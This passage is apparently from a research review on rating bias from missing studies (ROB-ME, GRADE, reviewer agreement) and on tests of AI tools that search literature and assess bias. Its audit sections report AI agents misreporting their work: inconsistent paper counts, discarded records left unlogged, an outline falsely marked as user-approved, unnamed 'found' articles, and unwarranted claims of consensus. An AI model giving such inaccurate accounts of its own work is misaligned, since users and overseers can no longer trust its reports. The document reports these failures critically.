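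Guyatt and colleagues admit that a reviewer assessing publication bias is "guessing at the presence of something that one cannot document". A GRADE rating of "undetected" may not show how thoroughly anyone looked. Guyatt and colleagues consider searches of trial registers and regulators' files unnecessary in most reviews because they are likely to find little, whereas Page, Higgins and Sterne treat the lack of a register search as a reason for concern. A review that skipped the registers could therefore pass GRADE's check and do badly on ROB-ME. The ratings are also hard to convert because GRADE has no equivalent of ROB-ME's "some concerns". In 2023, Page and colleagues had not yet worked out how ROB-ME ratings should feed into GRADE.

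ROB-MEN extends the approach to network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once and can estimate the difference between two drugs from trials of each against a third. A missing trial can therefore bias a comparison that it never made. Reviewers first judge each pair of treatments as either "no bias detected" or suspected bias favouring a named treatment (Chiocchia, 2023, which describes a web application for the tool). They then consider how much each direct comparison contributes to each estimate, whether small studies show different effects, and whether bias could come from comparisons that no study reported (Chiocchia, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2021, *ROB-MEN*). Finally, they rate each estimate as low risk, some concerns or high risk. The developers applied the tool to a network of 18 antidepressants.

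Naming the treatment that missing evidence favours improves the rating. If missing evidence probably makes a drug look better than it is, and the drug still looks useless, the conclusion is safer than "high risk" alone would suggest.

### Do two teams reach the same rating?

In *Variation observed in consensus judgments between pairs of reviewers*, Kanukula, McKenzie and colleagues (2023) tested how far pairs of reviewers agreed about 42 published meta-analyses on food or diet and health. Several of these researchers had helped to develop ROB-ME. They randomly sorted eight assessors into four pairs, and each pair rated 21 of the meta-analyses, so two pairs rated each one. Partners worked separately and then settled their differences, and neither pair knew the other's ratings. The study therefore compared consensus ratings, which are what a published review would contain.

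| Ratings from the two pairs | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Both "low risk" | 1 |
| Both "some concerns" | 9 |
| Both "high risk" | 8 |
| One "some concerns", one "high risk" | 18 |
| One "low risk", one "some concerns" | 3 |
| One "low risk", one "high risk" | 3 |

The two pairs gave the same rating to 18 of the 42 meta-analyses, or 43% (interval 28% to 59%). Kanukula and colleagues also report a higher figure of 76%, which counts ratings one step apart as two-thirds of an agreement.

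Some agreement would happen by luck, so they also calculated Gwet's agreement coefficient:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often assessors used each rating. A coefficient of 0 means they agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. With credit for near misses, the observed agreement was 76% and the chance agreement works out at 55%, so the coefficient is (0.76 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or 0.47. By a common convention, that is "moderate" agreement. But the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.80, so the true agreement could be anywhere from barely better than chance to quite good.

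The credit for near misses strongly affects the coefficient. Without it, the published counts give an observed agreement of 43%, a chance agreement of 29% and a coefficient of only about 0.19. Just three meta-analyses got ratings from opposite ends of the scale, but the pairs rarely used "low risk", so we would expect three or four such disagreements even if they had assigned ratings at random in the same proportions.

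A reader usually sees one team's rating and wants to know whether another team would have given the same one. Of the 37 "high risk" ratings in this study, the other pair of reviewers agreed with 16. Of the eight "low risk" ratings, they agreed with two and chose "high risk" for three. "Low risk" was apparently the least dependable rating, though eight is a small sample.

Agreement was better on most of the individual questions, from 69% to 81% on six of them. Every pair agreed that circumstances suggested unidentified studies for every meta-analysis, so that question didn't distinguish one meta-analysis from another, and some received low ratings despite the "yes". Agreement was lowest on the question about the pattern of results, which the assessors answered from a funnel plot, at 52% with a coefficient of 0.39. The coefficients for the questions give no credit for near misses, and the comparable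 coefficient for the overall rating is 0.19. Assessors agreed less on the overall rating than on the answers that went into it, probably because a disagreement on any one of several questions can change the rating.

### Possible explanations

Kanukula and colleagues expected pairs to agree better than the individual assessors in earlier studies of older tools, but the pairs did not. The researchers suggest that more training would help. Six of the eight assessors were master's or doctoral students, and although all eight had a manual and videos, none attended a workshop or saw worked examples. More training probably would help somewhat, since an earlier study of tools for non-randomised research found better agreement after intensive training.

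But a general lack of training can't fully explain the disagreement, because agreement differs widely between items within the same study. *Inconsistency in the items included in tools used in general health research* reports kappa, another coefficient that corrects for chance, from two studies of Cochrane's original tool. Kappa was 0.74 in one study and 0.86 in the other for whether trials had generated a properly random sequence, but only 0.13 and 0.40 for selective reporting. Articles often describe how the investigators randomised patients, but assessors have to infer what the investigators left out.

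The second explanation is that the assessors were judging other people's reviews. Reviewers who have spent months on a set of trials know them better, and may know which groups in the field tend not to publish. Only two of the eight assessors had done nutrition research. This explanation is plausible, but familiarity may change ratings without making them more accurate. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared the two groups' ratings of 109 physical therapy trials, using Cochrane's original risk-of-bias tool. Agreement on the overall risk of bias was almost exactly what chance would produce (kappa 0.02), and the comparison can't show which group was right. An AI assistant asked about a published meta-analysis is also judging someone else's review.

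Of the possible explanations for the disagreement, the small number of studies in each funnel plot has the clearest remedy. Forty percent of the meta-analyses had five or fewer studies. Some pairs disagreed because one saw evidence of bias in a plot and the other thought it had too few studies to show anything. If both had followed the ten-study rule, they would not have disagreed about this, but neither would have known any more about what was missing.

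Agreement might be better for drug trials. In 62% of the reviews, all the studies were non-randomised. Researchers seldom register such studies or publish their plans, so assessors had less to compare the reports with. Page and colleagues consider ROB-ME most suitable for randomised trials. The assessors also used a July 2022 version of the tool, while *A tool for assessing Risk Of Bias due to Missing Evidence*, its official website, lists the October 2023 version as current.

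As far as Kanukula and colleagues knew, theirs was the first study of agreement between people applying ROB-ME to published meta-analyses. One study with such a wide interval is weak evidence. Saadi, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools*, describe an easier way to gather more. They took 903 reviews that had used ROBINS-I, found studies that more than one review had rated, and compared the ratings. This would be harder for ROB-ME, because ratings from two reviews would be comparable only if the reviews pooled nearly the same studies.

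### How reviewers use the tool

Three recent reviews used ROB-ME when they had too few studies for a funnel plot test. Reviewers can apply the tool even if only one study has a result. But with few studies, the questions about patterns and sensitivity analyses are hard to answer, so the rating depends even more on the matrix and the search for unpublished work.

In *Exploring the impact of physical exercise regimens on health-related quality of life*, Färnqvist, Mälberg and colleagues (2025) planned to use funnel plots for meta-analyses of more than ten studies and ROB-ME for smaller ones. They pooled three trials of exercise after surgery for cancer of the oesophagus, with 284 patients, and found a difference of 0.77 points on a 100-point scale (−4.36 to 5.90). They reported no missing results and judged that the circumstances did not suggest any studies were missing.

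That second judgement is generous. Page and colleagues expect that studies could be missing from most reviews, except those restricted to studies identified before their results were known. Two of the three results were also not fully public. One came from the reviewers' own unpublished trial data, and the other needed standard deviations that the investigators supplied by email. Outsiders might have counted both as missing. Färnqvist and colleagues also tested whether an excluded trial changed the result, which is more useful than a rating. They had left out this trial of 23 patients because its report was not in English. It found a significant benefit, but the pooled result was still not significant when they added it.

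In *Treatment of Xerostomia with Mesenchymal Stem Cells*, Hansen, Carlander and colleagues (2026) pooled three trials of stem cell injections for dry mouth. They added ROB-ME after the fact to check for publication bias, although Page and colleagues recommend choosing which meta-analyses to assess at the planning stage. They had not searched grey literature or ClinicalTrials.gov, and a register would be the obvious place to find completed but unpublished trials of such a new treatment.

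Mogollón-Canal, Villamizar-Carrillo and colleagues (2026) sought the full text of 4,074 reports for *Early Adverse Experiences and the Likelihood of Substance Use Disorders* and could not get 4,060 of them. They searched no registers and did not write to researchers for further reports. They included nine studies and pooled three of them, with 721 participants, to estimate how the odds of a non-fatal overdose rise with each additional type of childhood adversity. The odds ratio was 1.16, with an interval from 1.06 to 1.28. A method that allows more for the small number of studies gave an interval from 0.95 to 1.41.

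The reviewers used ROB-ME to assess missing evidence for this estimate, although its developers designed it for the effects of treatments. Its questions cover studies missing because of their results, and don't clearly cover the 4,060 reports that the reviewers couldn't access. Many of those reports were doubtless irrelevant. Still, the number of unread reports is the first thing a reader should know about this review, but it might not change a ROB-ME rating.

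### What follows for an AI grade

Human ratings are a poor answer key for an AI assistant. An assistant that matched one pair of reviewers in the nutrition study 43% of the time would be doing as well as another human pair. Training it on one team's ratings could push that figure much higher, but might only teach it that team's habits. Combining many teams' ratings would reduce the noise, but not any error the teams share.

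An assistant could easily be more consistent than human reviewers, for example by always declining to interpret a plot of five studies. Consistency is useful, but Kanukula and colleagues measured only agreement between assessors, and two pairs of assessors can agree on a wrong rating. An assistant with many users would also repeat the same mistake for all of them, whereas separate human teams make at least partly different mistakes.

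There is a reasonable case for giving a rating anyway. Reviewers and guideline panels have long relied on risk-of-bias tools with mediocre agreement, and filling in a structured form makes people look at registers and protocols they might otherwise skip. These are good reasons to go through the steps, but weaker reasons to show readers the resulting rating. In the nutrition study, 76 of the 84 ratings were "some concerns" or "high risk", and a warning that applies to nine in ten meta-analyses is hardly more informative than a general caveat.

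Readers could easily misinterpret a ROB-ME rating of "high risk". They will probably assume that the conclusion is in doubt, although adding recovered studies changed statistical significance in only about a tenth of the mostly medical meta-analyses that researchers checked. An AI assistant should therefore not present a ROB-ME level as its grade for missing evidence.

The matrix and the reasons behind each answer are more useful to a reader than an overall rating such as "some concerns", even though reviewers sometimes disagree about them too. A reader who knows that a trial did report its complications can correct that cell of the matrix, which isn't possible with only the overall rating. For the lung surgery trials, an assistant could report that two known trials give no figures for complications, that exercise would still appear to help if both had found no effect, and that nobody has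 searched the registers for other trials.

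## Tests of AI tools at finding studies and judging bias

Before an AI assistant can report that two known trials of exercise before lung surgery give no figures for complications, it has to find the trials and notice that the figures are missing. It also has to record accurately where it looked. Researchers have mostly tested AI tools on finding studies. There is less evidence on whether the tools notice omissions, and the evidence on how well they describe their own searches comes from audits of a few systems.

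### Finding 102 known articles

Recall, the share of relevant studies that a search finds, is hard to measure because it requires a full list of those studies. Al Kalbani and colleagues had such a list for the Spanish plume, with 102 articles published between 1968 and 2023. One of the researchers had helped compile it for an earlier review. They gave five AI tools the same prompt, which named the four databases that the human reviewers had searched. They counted an article as found only if the tool's report named it. They ran the tools in late July and early August 2026, on each company's cheapest paid plan.

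| Tool | Model | Articles reported | Articles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 16 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Claude (web interface) | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 7 |

The five tools together found 57 articles and missed 45. The number missed may be lower, because Gemini's report gave a total of 35 articles but named only 16. Each tool found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the plume in depth.

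OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since August, but the model was probably not the main limit on how many articles were found, because Claude Opus 5 found twice as many through one product as through another. Al Kalbani and colleagues also tested the effect of access by running Codex and Claude Code twice with an identical prompt, once without a login and once signed in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions. Codex found 42 articles without the login and 82 with it, while Claude Code found 15 without it and 79 with it.

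Logging in also got the agents past some websites that had blocked them, so the test can't separate the effect of subscriptions from the effect of blocking. Each tool ran only once per condition, so some of the difference could be chance, but it seems very unlikely that chance alone explains a fivefold increase.

The break-even formula from the section on calculation shows how much this could matter to a reader. Suppose the studies an assistant found average an effect of 0.30, the reader's threshold is 0.20, and every study carries equal weight. If the assistant missed 60 of 102 studies, as Codex did without a login, the conclusion changes when the missing studies average less than 0.13. If it missed only 20, they would have to average below −0.21, which would mean harm. Giving the assistant a library login may therefore help the reader more than carefully wording a grade of what the search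 missed.

### Which journals and years were lost

The missing articles were concentrated in a few journals. The table shows how many articles at least one of the five tools found without a controlled login.

| Journal | Publisher | Articles on the list | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Journal of Climatology | Wiley | 6 | 6 |
| Weather and Forecasting | American Meteorological Society | 5 | 5 |
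| Monthly Weather Review | American Meteorological Society | 4 | 3 |
| Quarterly Journal of the Royal Meteorological Society | Wiley | 13 | 9 |
| Atmospheric Research | Elsevier | 7 | 4 |
| Weather | Wiley | 35 | 13 |
| Journal of Geophysical Research: Atmospheres | Wiley | 3 | 0 |

*Weather* published 22 of the 45 articles that no tool found. The tools did especially poorly on its scanned back issues, finding 2 of its 11 articles from before 2005, compared with 7 of 11 from other journals in the same period. Most of the gain from logging in came from Wiley, where each agent ended up with 53 of the 62 articles.

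The tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. This partly fits a complaint in *AI Is Ruining Scholarship*, a 2026 essay by Mya Poe and Dylan Dryer in the Chronicle of Higher Education. They write that AI-written reviews have a "missing middle", citing a few foundational works from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster of papers from 2023 onwards, with little in between. According to Academica's summary of the essay, *Gen AI's production of "missing-middle" literature reviews harms research*, they think such a review can't show how a field developed.

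Poe and Dryer blame publishers' paywalls for the tools' tilt towards recent work, and the login test mostly supports this explanation. After logging in, Codex found 72% of the articles from before 2000 and 74% of those from 2020 onwards, so its tilt had almost disappeared. Claude Code still found only 39% of the older articles, compared with 93% of the newer ones. The test provides little evidence about foundational works, because only four articles on the list date from before 1995.

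Access may not fully explain the omissions either, because an assistant can leave out a study it has opened. When Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles as files and asked for a written synthesis, NotebookLM cited the oldest and newest articles more often than those in between. Codex cited older articles more often, and Claude Code recent ones.

An assistant that misses older trials might understate a treatment's benefit if those trials recruited higher-risk patients. Publication bias usually overstates benefits, so the two errors could partly cancel, but nobody could tell from the assistant's answer alone whether they had.

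### Recall in medicine

Some specialised systems score much higher in tests on medical research. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) summarises results for TrialMind, a system that searches for clinical studies. On a benchmark of 100 published reviews containing 2,220 studies, its searches had a recall of 71% to 83%, compared with 14% to 23% for human-written searches. That comparison overstates the system's advantage over people, because human reviewers had found the benchmark studies in the first place.

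A benchmark built from published reviews can include only studies that some reviewer found, so a system with 100% recall on it could still miss every unpublished trial.

Cruz and colleagues also report that Otto-SR, the system that updated a set of Cochrane reviews in two days, kept 96.7% of the relevant studies during screening, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers. Screening means deciding which search results are relevant, so these figures don't cover studies that the search missed.

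Other models have done far worse at screening. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, reanalysed a test of 18 models on three biomedical reviews and found that 46 of the 54 runs missed more than half of the relevant papers. One small model rejected all 4,496 records it classified for one review, including 172 relevant ones, and still scored 96% for accuracy because nearly all the records were irrelevant. Many of the 18 were small models that few people would now choose for screening, but a model with high accuracy can still miss many relevant papers. On 9,695 software engineering articles, the most accurate model missed 63% of the relevant evidence, while another missed 6%.

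General-purpose research agents fall somewhere in between. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology study in which agents from OpenAI and Google retrieved papers with high precision but moderate recall, meaning that most of what they found was relevant but they missed a good deal. Readers can check the papers on a list, but they have no easy way to see which ones are missing.

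Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, had four tools from early 2025 write reviews about eye measurements that indicate disease elsewhere in the body. They warn that tools without access to paywalled papers may lean towards open-access ones. They also found that the AI tools sometimes paraphrased existing narrative reviews instead of going to the original studies. An assistant that does this inherits whatever the earlier reviewers missed, and can't tell how much that was. (Three of the researchers also worked on *Deep Research Agents*, so the two articles are not independent.)

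Neither article shows that paywalled studies have different results from open ones. Bias is more likely to arise because many tools can search only the abstracts of most papers. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2025) reports that Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, searches about 108 million abstracts but the full text of only about 12 million papers, all open-access. If investigators mention a disappointing outcome only in the body of the article, an abstract search for that outcome will miss the trial. The paper would then be an unreached study, but its absence would depend on its result, much as in non-reporting bias.

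A search of only titles, abstracts and keywords can miss much of what a full-text search finds. In the plume test, Web of Science, which searches only those fields, returned 11 results for the phrase "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which searches full text, returned 183.

### Repeating the same search

An assistant can also find different studies each time it runs. On 29 October 2025 and again on 2 November, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta the same ten questions about the measurement of research. The cited papers differed notably between the two rounds. For example, Asta's report on whether open access increases citations cited 38 papers the first time and 29 the second.

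The papers Asta cited also didn't match the ones it had retrieved. For a question on the h-index, a measure of a researcher's citations, Asta listed 30 relevant papers and cited 40. For another question, it listed 25 and cited 8. Some mismatch is by design, because Asta can cite papers mentioned in the passages it retrieves. But a reader who sees only the final list can't tell why a relevant paper is missing.

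Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, compared four widely available tools with a librarian's search over 16 runs. Plain-language prompts often returned too few papers, and those papers overlapped little with the librarian's list. Boolean queries, which join search terms with words such as AND and OR, increased the share of records that could be checked, but repeated runs still gave different results. Kudelka points out that a list can change between runs even when every record on it is correct.

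For a small meta-analysis like the one on coffee, that instability could determine the answer. Repeating the search a few times would show how much the answer depends on chance, but it would not reveal papers that every run misses for the same reason, such as a blocked website.

### Rating bias within trials

Tests of AI judgement have focused mostly on RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for rating bias within a randomised trial. It has 22 questions in five domains, and fixed rules turn the answers into a rating for each domain and for the trial. The domain closest to missing evidence covers whether investigators selected the reported result from several they had obtained.

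In *ROBOTO2*, Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 245 trials in children that experts had rated by hand. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of all the correct answers that the model gives. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.71 overall when it had the full article. On the questions about selective reporting, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3.

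Chintalapati and colleagues think the selective-reporting questions are hard because the answers may lie outside the trial report. Even a capable model can't compare the report with the original plan if it reads only the report. The human answers are also an unreliable standard, since two annotators who rated the same 20 trials had a kappa of only 0.40. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

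Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested ten more recent models, including GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They checked, among other things, whether a model's ratings followed from its own answers under RoB 2's rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the rules on which follow-up questions to answer or skip 98.88% of the time, but its consistency from start to finish was only 45.13%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a model can give a wrong answer and still apply the rules to it perfectly.

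Gemini's ratings matched its own answers between 58% and 99% of the time, depending on the domain. Multiplying the five rates gives about a 47% chance of a match in all five domains. This problem is easy to avoid by having ordinary software apply the rules that turn answers into ratings. In ROBOTO2, the model answers the questions and a program computes the ratings. A system that filled in ROB-ME could do the same, because ROB-ME also has an algorithm.

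Another problem found by Huang and colleagues is harder to fix through engineering. Using an older version of Cochrane's tool, they checked whether models cited the same passages that human reviewers had used to justify their ratings. Even when the passages closely matched, the models' ratings differed from the reviewers' in 19% to 40% of cases. Up to 48% of all a model's judgements were correct even though the passages it cited did not closely match the reviewers'. Huang and colleagues call these judgements blind guesses, which may be too harsh, since different passages in a trial report can support the same judgement.

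The wording of the questions also affects agreement. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) compared five models with human experts on a checklist for studies that follow people over time. On one question, the models agreed with the experts only about 10% of the time. The researchers then replaced vague terms, split questions that asked two things at once, and removed follow-ups that required inference. Agreement improved, even after correction for chance.

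The same approach might help with ROB-ME, which leaves the word "notably" undefined. A stated threshold would give human reviewers and AI assistants less to disagree about. The reader's decision threshold is a natural replacement for "notably", and it is closer to what the reader wants to know. This reduces the risk that the question becomes easier to answer only because the difficult judgement has been removed.

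### Noticing what an article leaves out

To detect selective non-reporting, an assistant must notice that something is missing. He, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested a similar skill in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*. CONSORT is a guideline that lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain. Pairs of experts checked 150 trial reports against its 37 items. They judged 70% of the items adequately reported, 15% inadequately reported or omitted, and 15% not applicable. Sixteen models then did the same task.

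Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two best models, got 81% of the items right, compared with the 70% a model would have got by calling every item adequate. Its kappa was only 0.28. Its F1 score was 0.89 on adequately reported items, but no model scored above 0.39 on inadequate or omitted ones.

The most common error was to treat "not reported" as "not applicable". If an article mentioned no changes to the trial's methods, models tended to mark the item as not applicable, while the experts marked it as an omission. Some of these disagreements depend on how strictly one reads the guideline, since a trial whose methods never changed has little to report. But the same error would be serious for a missing outcome. If an article gave no pain scores, a model would treat this as a sign that nobody had measured pain, which is the impression that selective non-reporting creates.

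More recent models may be stricter. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on applying STROBE, a reporting guideline for observational studies, to rheumatology articles. Overall agreement among the models, human reviewers and the articles' authors was 85%, but most of it came from easy items about presentation and context, and agreement was lower on items about methods. Junior reviewers tended to accept the authors' account, while senior experts and the models applied stricter standards.

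On the item about how a study handled missing data, the two models agreed substantially with each other (coefficient 0.67) but poorly with the junior reviewers. The models may share a mistake, so an assistant shouldn't present a second model's agreement as independent confirmation.

An assistant should find it easier to compare an article with its trial register entry than to judge the article alone, because the entry lists the planned outcomes to look for. The plume test gives some reason for optimism, because the tools were much better at locating text than at interpreting it. Every quotation in Codex's and Claude Code's databases of the 102 articles appeared word for word in the source. But of the articles that mention the plume only in passing, Codex classed 79% as substantial discussions of it, and Claude Code classed 40% that way. Similarly, an assistant could probably find that a planned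 pain score is missing more reliably than it could judge whether the investigators had hidden it.

### Ratings of missing evidence, and the systems that skip them

None of these tests covers ROB-ME or the publication-bias part of GRADE. Huang and colleagues list nine earlier benchmarks for automated bias assessment, all of which use versions of Cochrane's tool for individual trials. Good results on those benchmarks wouldn't automatically carry over to ROB-ME, because half of its eight questions concern studies that nobody has identified, so a model has no article to read.

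Several new systems carry out a whole review, from the search to a finished manuscript. Cruz and colleagues describe their own, PARIS, in which a main agent directs 15 specialised ones. They checked it against PRISMA 2020, a 27-item guideline for reporting systematic reviews. PARIS fully supports 8 items and partly supports 11. It doesn't support the other 8, which include every item on reporting bias, risk of bias within studies and certainty of evidence. The system can therefore produce a polished manuscript of 9,500 words without assessing whether missing evidence could change its conclusions.

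This omission matters less for PARIS than it would for a meta-analysis, because PARIS maps a field and does not estimate effects. Some other systems do more. Cruz and colleagues report that Otto-SR rates risk of bias. A pipeline called meta-pipe continues to meta-analysis and a GRADE assessment, but its published description includes no validation data. LUMEN also runs meta-analyses, and its results matched the direction of effect in published ones on 13 outcomes. This is a weak test of what LUMEN misses, because the direction can be right even when a lot of evidence is missing.

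PARIS includes something close to a grade for missing evidence. Before writing, it gives its collection of papers a QualityScore from 0 to 100, based partly on how many references the papers share, how often others cite them and how well they cover the topic. In a review of chatbots in university teaching, run in October 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5, the first collection of 79 papers scored 74.6. According to the accompanying report, only one paper was from before 2023, none covered older kinds of chatbot, and nine frequently cited works were missing. After the researcher asked for another search, the final collection had 100 papers, 19 of them from before 2023, and scored 81.9.

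The list of gaps was more useful than the score. With a different setting for how many shared references link two papers, the same 100 papers scored 74.0, slightly less than the collection scored before it was improved. In a second review, on methods for automating reviews, the agent couldn't obtain the citation data needed for the score, which could have been anywhere from 53 to 83 depending on those data. Cruz and colleagues advise reporting the components together because they are more informative than the overall grade. A missing-evidence grade built from similar components would probably have the same weakness.

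An AI reviewer within PARIS also misread QualityScore, accepting it as a substitute for a risk-of-bias assessment, which it was never meant to be. Human readers could easily make the same mistake.

### How accurately agents describe their searches

A reader can judge what is missing only if the assistant's account of its search is true. In the plume test, the totals from four of the five tools matched the number of articles they named. The fifth, Gemini Deep Research, reported that 35 articles had passed its screening of 277 records but did not name 19 of them, so nobody could check whether those were real or relevant. Ong and colleagues found a similar problem with the agent Manus, which wrote a review that appeared to cite nearly 300 papers, many of them missing from its reference list.

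Cruz and colleagues audited their own system by comparing the files its agents saved at each step. The second review, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the worst problems. One agent reported 114 accepted papers in its summary, 117 in its table and 125 in its decision log, while the final dataset contained 123. Another agent discarded off-topic papers during the search without recording them, which made the search look very precise, with 94% of the screened records included. That agent also saved one-sentence paraphrases in place of abstracts, so later agents judged each paper on a single sentence.

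The run's tracker also listed the outline as approved by the user, but the outline file was still marked as awaiting approval. The AI reviewer missed all the discrepancies in the counts and recommended accepting the manuscript with minor revisions.

These are failures of record-keeping, and they matter even if no agent intended to mislead. Anyone calculating what share of the literature the review missed would start from its counts of included and discarded papers. Miscounting the included papers by ten, or failing to record the discarded ones, would therefore introduce an error into the result.

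The chatbot review went better, with counts that stayed consistent throughout the selection of papers. The main agent recalculated them from the decision logs at every step, but it also used a newer model, which may explain part of the improvement. A program that counts log entries is still a better source for the number of papers screened than a model's summary. Cruz and colleagues advise users to recompute every number from the dataset and check the search log before trusting the collection.

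A complete log can still be misleading. In the chatbot review, a human was supposed to decide on the 72 borderline papers, but the researcher told the agent to do it. The agent wrote its own rule and decided on all of them. The log recorded this, but the system had no separate label for decisions that a human had delegated, so someone briefly describing the method could easily have credited them to a person.

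Agents may also overstate how settled the evidence is. Al Kalbani and colleagues told three tools not to describe anything as a consensus unless the articles showed one. NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus", and one expert reviewer noted that all three tools' answers became unusually confident when asked where the literature agreed. Instructions alone may therefore not make an assistant report uncertainty accurately.

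### Do models inherit the literature's optimism?

Language models learn from a published record that contains too many positive results. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that this bias leads models to overestimate how often experiments succeed. If so, an AI assistant might read every available paper and still be too optimistic about the ones it couldn't read.

Lee presents this as a hypothesis and proposes a way to test it. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov and show several models only what was known at the start, such as the drug, the disease and the design. Each model would estimate the probability of success, and the researchers would compare its estimates with the actual results. Lee expects models to overestimate the chance of success for trials that failed. A second experiment would also give the models records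 of past successes, past failures or both, to see whether examples of failure correct the estimates. The paper reports no results from either experiment.

The argument is plausible but far from conclusive. The published record also contains many articles about publication bias, and Lee cites the well-known figure that over 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials never reach approval. A model that has learned that figure could give a new drug quite a low chance of success. The proposed test would also need trials that finished after the model's training data ended, because otherwise the model might repeat outcomes from that data.

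Existing tests of AI judgement have produced mixed results. The models in He and colleagues' study were too generous, calling items adequately reported when they weren't. Chintalapati and colleagues found that models chose "high risk" or "no information" more often than human reviewers did. Both studies are about how well investigators conducted or reported their trials, so they are only indirect evidence on whether models expect trials to succeed.

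Even a modest bias could greatly change a missing-evidence grade. In the earlier example with two unreported trials, expecting them to average 0.30 instead of 0.15 cut the risk that the full effect was below 0.20 from 36% to 8%. An over-optimistic assistant could therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still present a fragile conclusion as safe. It can reduce this danger by taking the expected average from recovered studies of similar treatments, where they exist, and showing how the risk changes under a more pessimistic assumption.

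## Whether a stated grade helps readers

Even an accurate missing-evidence grade is useless if readers ignore it, and it could do harm if they misread it. No experiment seems to have tested such a grade on readers. The closest evidence comes from experiments on caveats about unpublished studies, labels for the quality of evidence, uncertainty ranges for official statistics, and AI answers with statements of uncertainty.

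### The case for a grade

Few readers will study a search log, since few even look at the sources an answer cites. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people clicked on references in ChatGPT's answers about 12% of the time, and less often with the other chatbots in the study. Most were satisfied with the answers anyway. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of an AI system for literature reviews, 22 of 63 participants said they would accept the system's summaries and reports without further checks. Even among peer reviewers, 23 of 30 in a survey for *GhostCite* (2026) did not thoroughly check references.

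People check an AI's answer more when the question is hard and the tools for checking are in front of them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions, with an AI answer, links and a search box on the same screen. Participants who saw no uncertainty scores opened links on an estimated 56% of questions. But opening links seldom reveals a study that the assistant missed.

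To grade the risk from 40 unopened papers, the assistant also has to choose a conclusion and a threshold and work out how those papers could affect the conclusion. A log leaves that work to the reader. Some readers want that kind of help. *A very first clue on the subject* reports on focus groups that discussed German summaries of psychological meta-analyses. Participants wanted an overall statement of how reliable the results were, which the summaries lacked. One asked, "Are there reliable effects or not?" A missing-evidence grade would answer only part of that question.

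The weakest argument for grades is that they could let readers compare answers, for example about two drugs for the same condition. Comparison requires a common standard, and pairs of human reviewers using the same tool gave the same rating only 43% of the time. One assistant might apply its own standard consistently, but "low risk" from one company's assistant may not mean the same as "low risk" from another's.

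### Labels and caveats about evidence

Readers who see no grade apparently assume that the evidence is good. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,140 Americans. Participants saw an infographic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19, with the quality of the evidence labelled "high", "low" or not at all. Compared with no label, the "low" label reduced trust in the information by 0.25 standard deviations and perceived effectiveness by 0.19, while the "high" label made no significant difference.

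These effects are small. In the first experiment, trust averaged 4.1 out of 7 with the "low" label and 4.7 with the "high" one. Intentions to wear eye protection differed in only one of the two experiments, by 0.18 standard deviations. The labels covered the quality of the evidence as a whole, so we can't tell how readers would react to a label about missing studies alone.

The closest test of a message about missing studies comes from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which had struggled to obtain the hidden reboxetine trials. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned members of the German public to read one of eight summaries about an imaginary tinnitus drug, Oroxil, all with the same numbers. The first summary stated that studies "show" Oroxil can reduce tinnitus,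 and the others that studies "indicate" it may. The table shows how 1,588 readers responded.

| Version of the summary | Thought the drug proven or possibly helpful | Average intention to take it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies "show" an effect | 67% | 3.32 |
| Studies "indicate" an effect, no caveat | 62% | 3.26 |
| More research needed | 63% | 3.30 |
| Company has not published all its studies | 63% | 3.26 |
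| Participants had all been exposed to noise at work | 63% | 3.26 |
| Few participants | 60% | 3.24 |
| Few participants and unpublished studies | 65% | 3.34 |
| All three specific caveats | 53% | 3.20 |

The caveat about unpublished studies barely changed how effective readers thought the drug was, although Büchter and colleagues had expected it to lower perceived effectiveness more than the other caveats would. Readers who learned that the company was holding back studies were as willing to take the drug as those who saw no caveat. With about 190 people in each group, a large effect is unlikely, but the data can't rule out a drop of around nine percentage points in the share who thought the drug might help.

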